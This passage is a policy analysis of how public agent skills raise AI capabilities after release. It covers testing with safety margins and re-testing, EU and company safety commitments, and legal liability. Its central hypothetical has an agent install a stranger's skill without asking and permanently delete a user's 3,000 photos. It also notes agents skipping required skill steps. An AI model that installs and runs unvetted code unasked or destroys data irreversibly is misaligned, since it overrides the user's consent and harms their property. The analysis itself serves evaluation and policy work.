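Developers can also try to measure the most a model can do and then leave room for later gains, without having to predict which skills people will publish. To draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation, testers can give it more time, more attempts, a better harness and extra training, and they can use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

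The number of attempts matters especially for dangerous tasks. If an agent fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. An agent with a 5% success rate would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Testers can also give the agent curated skills, which experts write for the task. Liu and colleagues loaded all the curated skills and treated the results as an upper bound on what those skills could add. Results can differ greatly depending on whether the agent must load the skills or can choose among them. Qwen3.5 passed 20.5% of tasks with no skills, 31.6% when it could choose which curated skills to load, and 41.2% when it had to load them all. Testers who let Qwen3.5 choose would have measured only about half of the gain it got from loading every skill.

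The result with loaded skills is only an approximate ceiling. *OpenSkillEval* (2026), an automated audit of public skills, found that agents sometimes skip or change a skill's steps even when they are required to use it. An expert's skill may also not be the best possible. As described earlier, GPT-6 Luna did better with skills that an agent had written and repeatedly revised than with human-curated ones.

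Even so, expert-written skills are useful for testing whether an agent can do dangerous tasks. If the agent fails with an expert's procedure in its context, a stranger's public skill is less likely to make it succeed. If the agent succeeds, the developer should assume the model has the ability, whether or not anyone has published such a skill. The testers would have to keep these skills secret, because a good one would be dangerous in itself.

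The size of the safety margin is harder to decide. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that passes 50% of a set of tests, and a new model passes 35%. Adding a margin of 8 points, about the gain from public skills on Terminal-Bench, puts the model at 43%, below the threshold. Adding 17 points, about the average gain from curated skills on SkillsBench, puts it at 52%, so the developer would have to apply the stronger safeguards.

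A developer could forecast uplift from how much people improved its earlier models after release, and from the compute-equivalent gains discussed earlier. But Anthropic's experience suggests that such forecasts are unreliable. An early version of its safety policy required a buffer to cover models scaled up sixfold. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that one set of tests wasn't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The effects of new skills are probably harder to forecast than those of scaling up a model, because one skill can have a large effect on one task and none on the rest.

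### Treating test results as temporary

If neither a registry copy nor a margin can cover everything that people will publish, developers can treat test results as temporary and repeat the tests. They can then measure existing skills instead of forecasting future ones. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey of the field, found gaps in how researchers track skills over time and called for continual evaluation.

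A developer could combine several triggers for a new test:

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | Gradual improvement in skills and harnesses | A powerful skill published the day after a test |
| A popular harness adds skill search | A sudden rise in the number of agents using public skills | Private harnesses |
| Someone publishes a skill in a dangerous field | The rare skill that matters most | Private skills, and skills with misleading descriptions |
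| The score on a small, frequent test rises sharply | Uplift from any cause on the tested tasks | Dangerous tasks outside the test |

The small, frequent test could be cheap. In *SkillSeek*, an agent that searched for skills and rewrote them cost about $0.58 per task. At that price, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost about $290. Stronger models and longer tasks would cost more, but even at 100 times the price, each monthly test would cost about $29,000. Trials with human participants and expert graders are much harder to repeat.

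Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's early policy required new tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out the models' full abilities, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, although it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

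With re-testing, people can use a new ability before the developer knows about it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can warn them of a danger found in a new test but can't remove their copies.

### Allowing only the tested tools

An organisation can avoid much of the problem by letting its agents use only skills it has tested. If it approved twelve skills, for example, it could test all 66 pairs, and any new skill would have to pass the same tests before the agents could use it. The harness would have to block all other skills, and the organisation would have to prevent the approved ones from fetching new instructions from the web.

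Limiting an agent to a fixed set of skills works best for a company that controls its agents' harness and network access. A model developer can impose such limits in its own products, but has little control over harnesses that its customers build, and none over downloaded models. The agent also can't find a skill for an unexpected job, such as the overnight file conversion. It may still be able to write its own scripts, so the limit doesn't fully determine what it can do.

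### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly covers testing with realistic tools, leaving a safety margin and repeating assessments. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose legal duties the next section discusses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the code, but xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor Reflection, a company discussed below, is on the Commission's list of signatories.

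The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, covers a model's "affordances", including its access to tools and to other AI systems. It doesn't mention agent skills, and the Commission published it three months before the common skill format appeared.

| Provision | What signatories commit to | How it could apply to skills |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 2 | Considering, where reasonably foreseeable, the software that people may build the model into | Harnesses that can search registries |
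| Measure 1.2 | Running lighter tests at chosen trigger points, which may include changes in affordances | A quick test when a major harness adds skill search |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring the model after release, for example by watching software repositories | Looking for new skills in dangerous fields |
| Measure 4.1 | Leaving a safety margin that considers later capability gains and incomplete elicitation | An allowance for uplift from skills |
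| Measure 7.2 | Listing foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would fail | A public skill that lets the agent pass a particular dangerous test |
| Measure 7.6 | Updating the safety report if something seriously undermines that justification, such as access to additional tools | A new assessment after a large change in available skills |
| Appendix 3.2 | Matching the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the tool access expected in normal use | Tests with skills available |

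Appendix 3.2 provides the strongest argument for including skills in release tests. Signatories have to consider how people already use similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own models. By late 2026, find-skills had more than four million installs and the main coding agents all supported skills, so a developer could hardly claim that skill use was unforeseeable. The requirement to match what likely misusers could do also supports testing with purpose-written skills, because a skilled attacker could write a skill instead of waiting for one to appear in a registry.

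The other provisions leave more to the developer. A change in affordances is only an example of what can trigger lighter tests, and watching repositories is only an example of monitoring. Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Two developers could therefore both follow the chapter and make very different allowances for skills.

The deadline in Measure 7.6 depends on where a change comes from. If a developer deliberately changes its model, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. The chapter's glossary counts a model with access to different tools as a different version, so this rule would probably apply to a developer that added registry search to its own product. If a third party publishes a powerful skill, the deadline is a "reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of it.

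Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A developer might claim this exception because it had changed nothing itself, even if the public registries had doubled in size. That would be hard to defend because affordances include tool access, but the chapter doesn't specify how many new skills would amount to a material change.

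The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model tests. At its average growth rate between March and July 2026, ClawHub would add about 8,400 listings in those four weeks. The developer would therefore need to set a date for its registry copy and use the monitoring to look for important skills published later.

The safety report must describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The EU's AI Office could therefore find out whether an agent had skills available during testing. The public might not learn this, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

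### What companies report about their tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies mainly on regular reassessment. It commits Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A new skill or harness doesn't trigger an extra analysis, so Anthropic normally wouldn't cover any uplift from skills until the next regular report.

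The policy's capability thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could include a model with skills. But Anthropic now leaves itself more discretion than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

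*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

These scores are a baseline from December 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still in force, and they measure written commitments, not the quality of the tests. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and outsiders can't judge a safety margin without knowing what limit it protects. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, which a developer would have to do to notice an unexpected skill. Stelling and colleagues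 point out that better scaffolding can make new protections necessary even if the model hasn't changed.

A late-2025 table by the Future of Life Institute gives more detail on the tests themselves. It summarises the elicitation that eight developers reported for one model each:

| Developer and model | Reported elicitation | Third-party skills listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools, harnesses, extended reasoning, revised prompts, versions without refusals | None |
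| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools, repeated attempts, extra training, scaffolding | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools, harnesses, repeated attempts, revised prompts | None |

The table lists no reported elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The three models above came out before the common skill format, so their testers could hardly have used skills in that format, and the table is weak evidence about what the developers of those three models do now. It does show that these developers already adapted tools and harnesses for safety tests. Giving the agent a searchable collection of skills would be a natural next step.

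Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any models it had released, and names test suites such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Readers can't tell from a strong result on these suites whether public skills would have improved it further. To make that clear, a system card would need to list the skills available in each test, or state that there were none.

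Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discusses the effect of the harness more openly than most. Reflection tested Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 50 hacking challenges, with up to 1,000 commands for each. The sandboxes had no internet access, so the agent couldn't search a registry. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one.

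Reflection used a harness that it hadn't tuned for cybersecurity, and it acknowledges that a stronger one would probably raise Beam's scores. It still rated the cyber risk as "Limited", its lower rating, because Beam's performance dropped sharply on the harder challenges. This argument is reasonable, but Reflection didn't test it by running Beam in a stronger harness or with expert-written skills, and it gives no figure for the margin.

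The rating also depends on a comparison with other open models, so it could miss uplift that affects the whole field. If public skills improved Beam and the other models equally, Beam's relative position would stay the same even though each model had become more dangerous.

In another of Reflection's results, Beam averaged 27.9% on a biosecurity task, but 51.6% when testers counted only its best score from three attempts. Reflection attributes the uneven results mainly to Beam choosing and carrying out methods inconsistently. The written procedures in a skill can help with that inconsistency, so a test without skills may underestimate what the model could do with them.

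### Ordinary tasks and rare dangerous ones

For average performance on ordinary tasks, the evidence favours testing the model thoroughly and adding a margin to its score. In most of the early tests, agents gained only a few points from skills they found themselves. A margin of about 25 points would have covered nearly all the average gains from skills in the studies described earlier, including those with curated skills. Harness changes have sometimes produced larger gains, so testers should try several strong harnesses instead of relying on the margin to cover them. A generous margin would sometimes lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but it would avoid a full new assessment whenever the registries grew.

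A safety margin based on averages isn't enough for rare dangerous tasks. On one SkillsBench task, curated skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. A developer that had added a margin of 25 points to the first figure would have expected about 27%. Covering the whole jump would take a margin of more than 90 points, which is impractical because it would put almost every model over the threshold.

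Averages can also hide rare successes by people using a model. Reflection asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or another open model, Kimi K3. The plans were hypothetical and never tested in a laboratory. The median score was zero in both groups, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial was too small to show how often such exceptions would occur or how much installing a relevant skill would change the result.

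The evidence therefore favours including skills in tests of dangerous tasks, and repeating those tests when something relevant changes. Testers should use expert-written skills to estimate what a capable attacker could achieve, and a registry search to estimate what a novice could find. They can concentrate on a few dangerous fields to avoid testing hundreds of millions of pairs. This recommendation relies partly on results from ordinary tasks, because no published study appears to have measured how much access to a public registry helps an agent with the most dangerous ones.

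Developers who release a model's weights have the most reason to do this testing beforehand. A company that hosts its model can restrict it if a re-test gives worrying results, but Reflection can't recall the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

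## Who is legally responsible for capabilities added after release

No court appears to have ruled on a loss caused by a skill that an agent installed by itself, but existing laws on products, negligence and contracts apply. The outcome of a claim depends on what the victim lost, where they live and whose brand the agent carries.

Suppose a photo-storage company sells an agent under its own brand, built from one firm's harness and another firm's model. A customer, Ana, asks the agent to remove duplicate pictures from her family album. Without asking her, the agent searches a public registry, installs a free skill by a hobbyist and runs its script. The script treats similar pictures as duplicates and permanently deletes 3,000 photographs. Ana has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €1,000 to restore most of them.

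### What Ana could claim in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Software counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online.

The directive covers the destruction of data that a person doesn't use for work, so Ana can claim her €1,000. Whether she can also claim for the sentimental value of pictures she never recovers depends on national law. She would have no claim under the directive if the files belonged to her business, and the laboratory in the overnight example couldn't use it to claim for corrupted measurements either. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Ana couldn't use it to claim if the agent had sent €1,000 to the wrong account.

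Ana would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider the effect of any ability to "acquire new features" after release. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

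Ana's best argument is therefore that the agent itself was defective when the company sold it, because it could run a stranger's script on the only copy of her photographs. The company could reply that customers want an agent that can learn new tasks, but it would still have to explain why the agent didn't make a backup first.

### Five possible defendants

The photo company is the easiest to hold liable, because anyone who puts their own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if other firms made the parts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the directive's effects, reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell agents under their own brand.

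The photo company is also liable for defective components that it or others added within its control. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", so a skill could be one. Control includes authorising or consenting to what a third party adds. But a manufacturer does not consent merely by making an addition technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit an addition.

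These rules fit a harness that reads whatever skills its user puts in a folder, since the manufacturer has only made adding skills technically possible, but they don't clearly cover an agent that chooses and installs a skill itself. Ana could argue that the manufacturer built the product to make the addition, so no separate consent was needed. The manufacturer could answer that it never approved this skill or its author. No court has decided between these arguments.

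In the directive's nearest example, a television maker advertises a video app that the buyer has to download from another company, and the television maker is liable for defects in the app. A company that advertises that its agent can "find any skill you need" would be closer to this example than one whose agent only supports skills, although it would be promoting a whole registry rather than one known app.

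The harness's maker is liable if the harness was itself defective and made the agent defective. If the harness installed skills without asking by default, Ana could blame its design. If it asked by default and the photo company switched the prompts off, the harness's maker would have a much better defence.

The model's developer has a similar defence. A component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer could argue that the harness, not the model, allowed the installation and the deletion. Ana could still argue that a safe model would have detected that the script deleted files permanently. Developers that also make the harness, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their coding agents, would find it harder to blame the harness.

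The directive does not cover the hobbyist, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing does not by itself qualify a skill for this exemption. A company that publishes a free skill to attract customers to its paid service may be acting commercially, and so may an author who collects personal data in exchange for the skill. A manufacturer that builds non-commercial software into a product it sells is liable for that software's defects.

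Courts have also not decided whether a text-only skill is a product under the directive. Software is a product, but information, such as the content of an e-book, is not. A SKILL.md file is ordinary prose, but it directs a machine. The directive treats design files that control machine tools as products, which supports treating skills the same way, but that rule covers only files for making physical objects. Most public skills are only text, so the answer would affect most authors who publish commercially.

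A registry that only hosts the hobbyist's files is unlikely to be held liable. The rule that can make online marketplaces liable covers sales by traders to consumers, not a hobbyist's free skill. It applies if consumers would think the marketplace supplied the product itself and the marketplace fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. A catalogue that rewrites skills and publishes them commercially under its own name, as Chainguard does, is more likely to be held liable because it could count as a manufacturer.

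Ana's own fault as the user could reduce her compensation, for example if she had turned off a backup feature or ignored a clear warning. The hobbyist's mistake would not reduce what the company owes her. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a share from the others.

Ana may not know which skill her agent used, especially if it loaded the skill without saving it. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose evidence it has, the court must presume that the agent was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

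### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software supplied on its own. If the photo company launched its agent in November 2026, Ana might have a much weaker claim.

The law can treat a substantially modified product as a new one. Unless other product safety rules set a different test, a substantial change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee and create or increase a hazard. Installing one skill might meet this test, but nobody knows how courts will apply it to an agent that modifies itself. A company that foresaw such installations in its risk assessment could deny that the change was substantial, but someone suing it could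 use the same assessment to show that the company knew about the danger.

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law, and people normally can't use it to sue private companies until their country has done so. In an August 2026 update, LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws, and eight other countries as having published bills. It also reported that national rules were diverging on compensation for non-material damage, which would affect Ana's claim for the sentimental value of her photographs.

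Germany was one of the eight. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a news report on the reform, its parliament passed the law in October and the law takes effect on 9 December. The report says the practical consequences for apps and updates will become clear only with the first court decisions.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets authorities regulate AI systems and fine companies, but it doesn't compensate people like Ana. A breach of the Act could still help her claim, because courts presume a product defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

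A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional (Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). The photo company is therefore the provider of its agent, and Ana is neither a provider nor a deployer. A museum that used the agent to manage its archive would be a deployer.

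Article 25 makes a deployer or another third party take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- They put their own name on the system.
- They substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use. Suppose a small business asks its general office agent to rank 80 applicants, and the agent installs a recruitment skill. The business probably becomes a provider because it chose the new purpose, whether or not the agent needed a skill. The case is harder if the business asked the agent only to "deal with these emails" and the agent decided to rank the applicants. Article 25 applies to people and organisations, and no court has decided whether a business changes the purpose by leaving its agent free to do so.

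The European Commission's draft guidelines suggest that splitting the work into small steps would not avoid the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats an agentic system as high-risk when its linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The second situation is substantial modification. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated does not count. The paper argues that agents fundamentally challenge this approach when they discover new ways of using tools or extend their scope by combining them. It recommends that providers keep versioned records of an agent's state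 while it runs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a modification was substantial.

Being only text does not seem to stop a skill from counting as a substantial modification, because the definition concerns the effect of a change and not the technique. A deployer might still argue that it does. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) anticipated a similar tactic, in which a deployer tries to avoid the provider's duties by changing a model's behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning, even if the effect is the same. A company whose high-risk agent installs skills freely could face serious consequences because, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, each substantial modification creates a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

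The Commission hasn't settled these points. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

### Whether a skill makes someone a model provider

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations used to measure compute), the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

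A person who writes a skill uses no training compute. Even if regulators counted the compute an agent used to write one, the total would be very small. The *Skill∞* method described earlier used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so each skill would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Freshfields reports a fallback threshold for cases where the original compute is unknown. For models without systemic risk, which have the lower threshold, it is one-third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 19,000 times the compute used for the skill.

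Compute may not be the only test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes it as a rule of thumb and says the main question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, a regulator could try to argue that a very powerful skill makes such a change.

The argument would probably fail because installing a skill changes the system around the model, not the model itself, so neither the hobbyist nor Ana would become a model provider. The developer keeps its duties for the original model, including any commitments under the voluntary code of practice.

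This result is sensible for the hobbyist, who couldn't carry out a model developer's duties. But it also means the compute test misses capability gains from skills, even when good skills help as much as moving to a stronger model. Regulators would have to address those gains through the developer's continuing duties or the rules for AI systems.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* lists the new dates for high-risk systems. The European Commission (2026) confirmed that most other rules and its enforcement powers would apply from 2 August.

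| Duties | Date they start to apply | Relevance to skills |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The model's developer, not the skill's author |
| Most transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Agents that interact with people |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems released before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Agents that generate content, with or without skills |
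| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | The recruitment example |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Agents that act as safety components, for example in machinery |

A business whose agent installs a recruitment skill today might meet the conditions in Article 25, but the high-risk duties that would follow don't apply for another year. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, already apply to its decisions.

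### The same loss in the United States

If Ana lived in California, she could sue for negligence, product liability or both. The state's general negligence rule, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". Ana would argue that a careful company wouldn't let an agent run unknown scripts on customers' only copies of their files. The company might respond that her loss was only financial, which American negligence law often doesn't compensate. The case could therefore depend on whether deleted photographs count as damaged property.

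Baker Botts explains that since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule could cover the model's developer, the harness's maker and the photo company. It might also cover the hobbyist if adding a skill counts as modifying an AI system, a question no court appears to have decided.

The law removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* preserves defences about causation and foreseeability, and defendants can also argue that others were at fault. The photo company could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen this particular error. Ana could reply that it should have foreseen this kind of error because it let the agent install skills nobody had checked.

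Suppose Ana spent $1,000 on recovery, and a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the photo company, 30% to the hobbyist and 10% to her. She could recover $900. In California, jointly liable defendants can each owe the full recoverable economic loss, so she could collect the entire $900 from the photo company if the hobbyist couldn't pay.

Product liability would be less certain, because courts haven't settled when software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. By that reasoning, the script that deleted Ana's photographs is more likely to count as a product than a skill that contains only text.

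In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question. The decision gives more support to a claim about the photo agent's design than to one about the skill's wording.

The registry would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. The law should protect a registry that only hosts the hobbyist's files. Protection is less certain if the registry rewrites skills, or if Ana bases her claim on the registry's own promise that a skill was safe. Courts disagree about whether a service's recommendations are its own speech, which could matter when an agent installs the skill a registry ranks first. No court appears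 to have applied Section 230 to a skill an agent chose.

State laws on frontier models would not help Ana. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is due to add similar duties in January 2027. Both laws address catastrophic risks, and state officials enforce them. Neither gives individuals a right to sue over deleted photographs.

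### How contracts shift the loss

Most companies and authors in this chain disclaim responsibility for third-party skills. GitHub and Replit, for example, leave it to users to check outside skills. Many free skills use the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is" and excludes the author's liability. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 disclaimed responsibility for third-party services and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

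These terms depend on someone having accepted them, but Ana never saw the skill or its licence. Most American states have a law that lets automated programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent that installs a skill unasked binds its user to the author's disclaimer.

Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so the photo company couldn't rely on its terms to avoid paying Ana for her deleted data. It could still rely on them for losses the directive doesn't cover, unless consumer law or other rules made the terms invalid.

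Financial losses are the most important example, and users may have the least legal protection against them. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. If a faulty skill made Ana's agent pay the wrong person, the bank could refuse to refund her and the directive wouldn't cover the loss. She would have to rely on payment law, a negligence claim or her contract with the photo company.

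### Who should pay

Some scholars would place more liability on model developers. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Weil would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer had risked a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. These rules would give developers a reason to test for capabilities that skills might add.

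One objection to holding developers liable is that they often can't see or control which skills an agent installs, especially when people download the model. If developers had to pay for every faulty script, they might stop releasing models openly or block useful skills. This objection is strong in Ana's case, because the script was faulty and the model added little to the danger. It is weaker when a skill helps a user carry out a dangerous task that relies mainly on the model's own knowledge.

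Others focus on the companies that deploy AI. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging the people and companies behind AI systems by objective standards such as reasonable care, since the systems have no intentions. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

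Deployers can choose which permissions to give an agent, but a small business may not understand the harness it buys. The division between provider and deployer is also hard to apply when several companies each build part of the agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the division no longer holds when a deployer takes an openly available model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. That deployer has changed what the system can do far more than an ordinary customer would, so there is a stronger case for treating it as a developer than for treating a shop that switches on a finished agent as one.

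The argument for making users pay is that they choose the task, grant access and receive the benefit. This argument is reasonable when a user turns off warnings and tells the agent to install any skill it chooses. But Ana didn't know the agent would install anything, and the studies of permission prompts suggest that a quick "yes" wouldn't have shown that she understood the risk. Always holding users liable would also give companies little reason to build safer defaults.

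For losses like Ana's, the best starting point is to hold responsible whoever decided that the agent could install skills without asking. That would be the harness's maker if this was the default, the photo company if it changed the default, and Ana if she knowingly overrode a clear and effective safeguard. Each could have easily prevented the loss by requiring approval or making the agent work on copies. This rule works less well for dangerous capabilities, because the victims may be strangers and the harm may exceed what any of these parties could pay.
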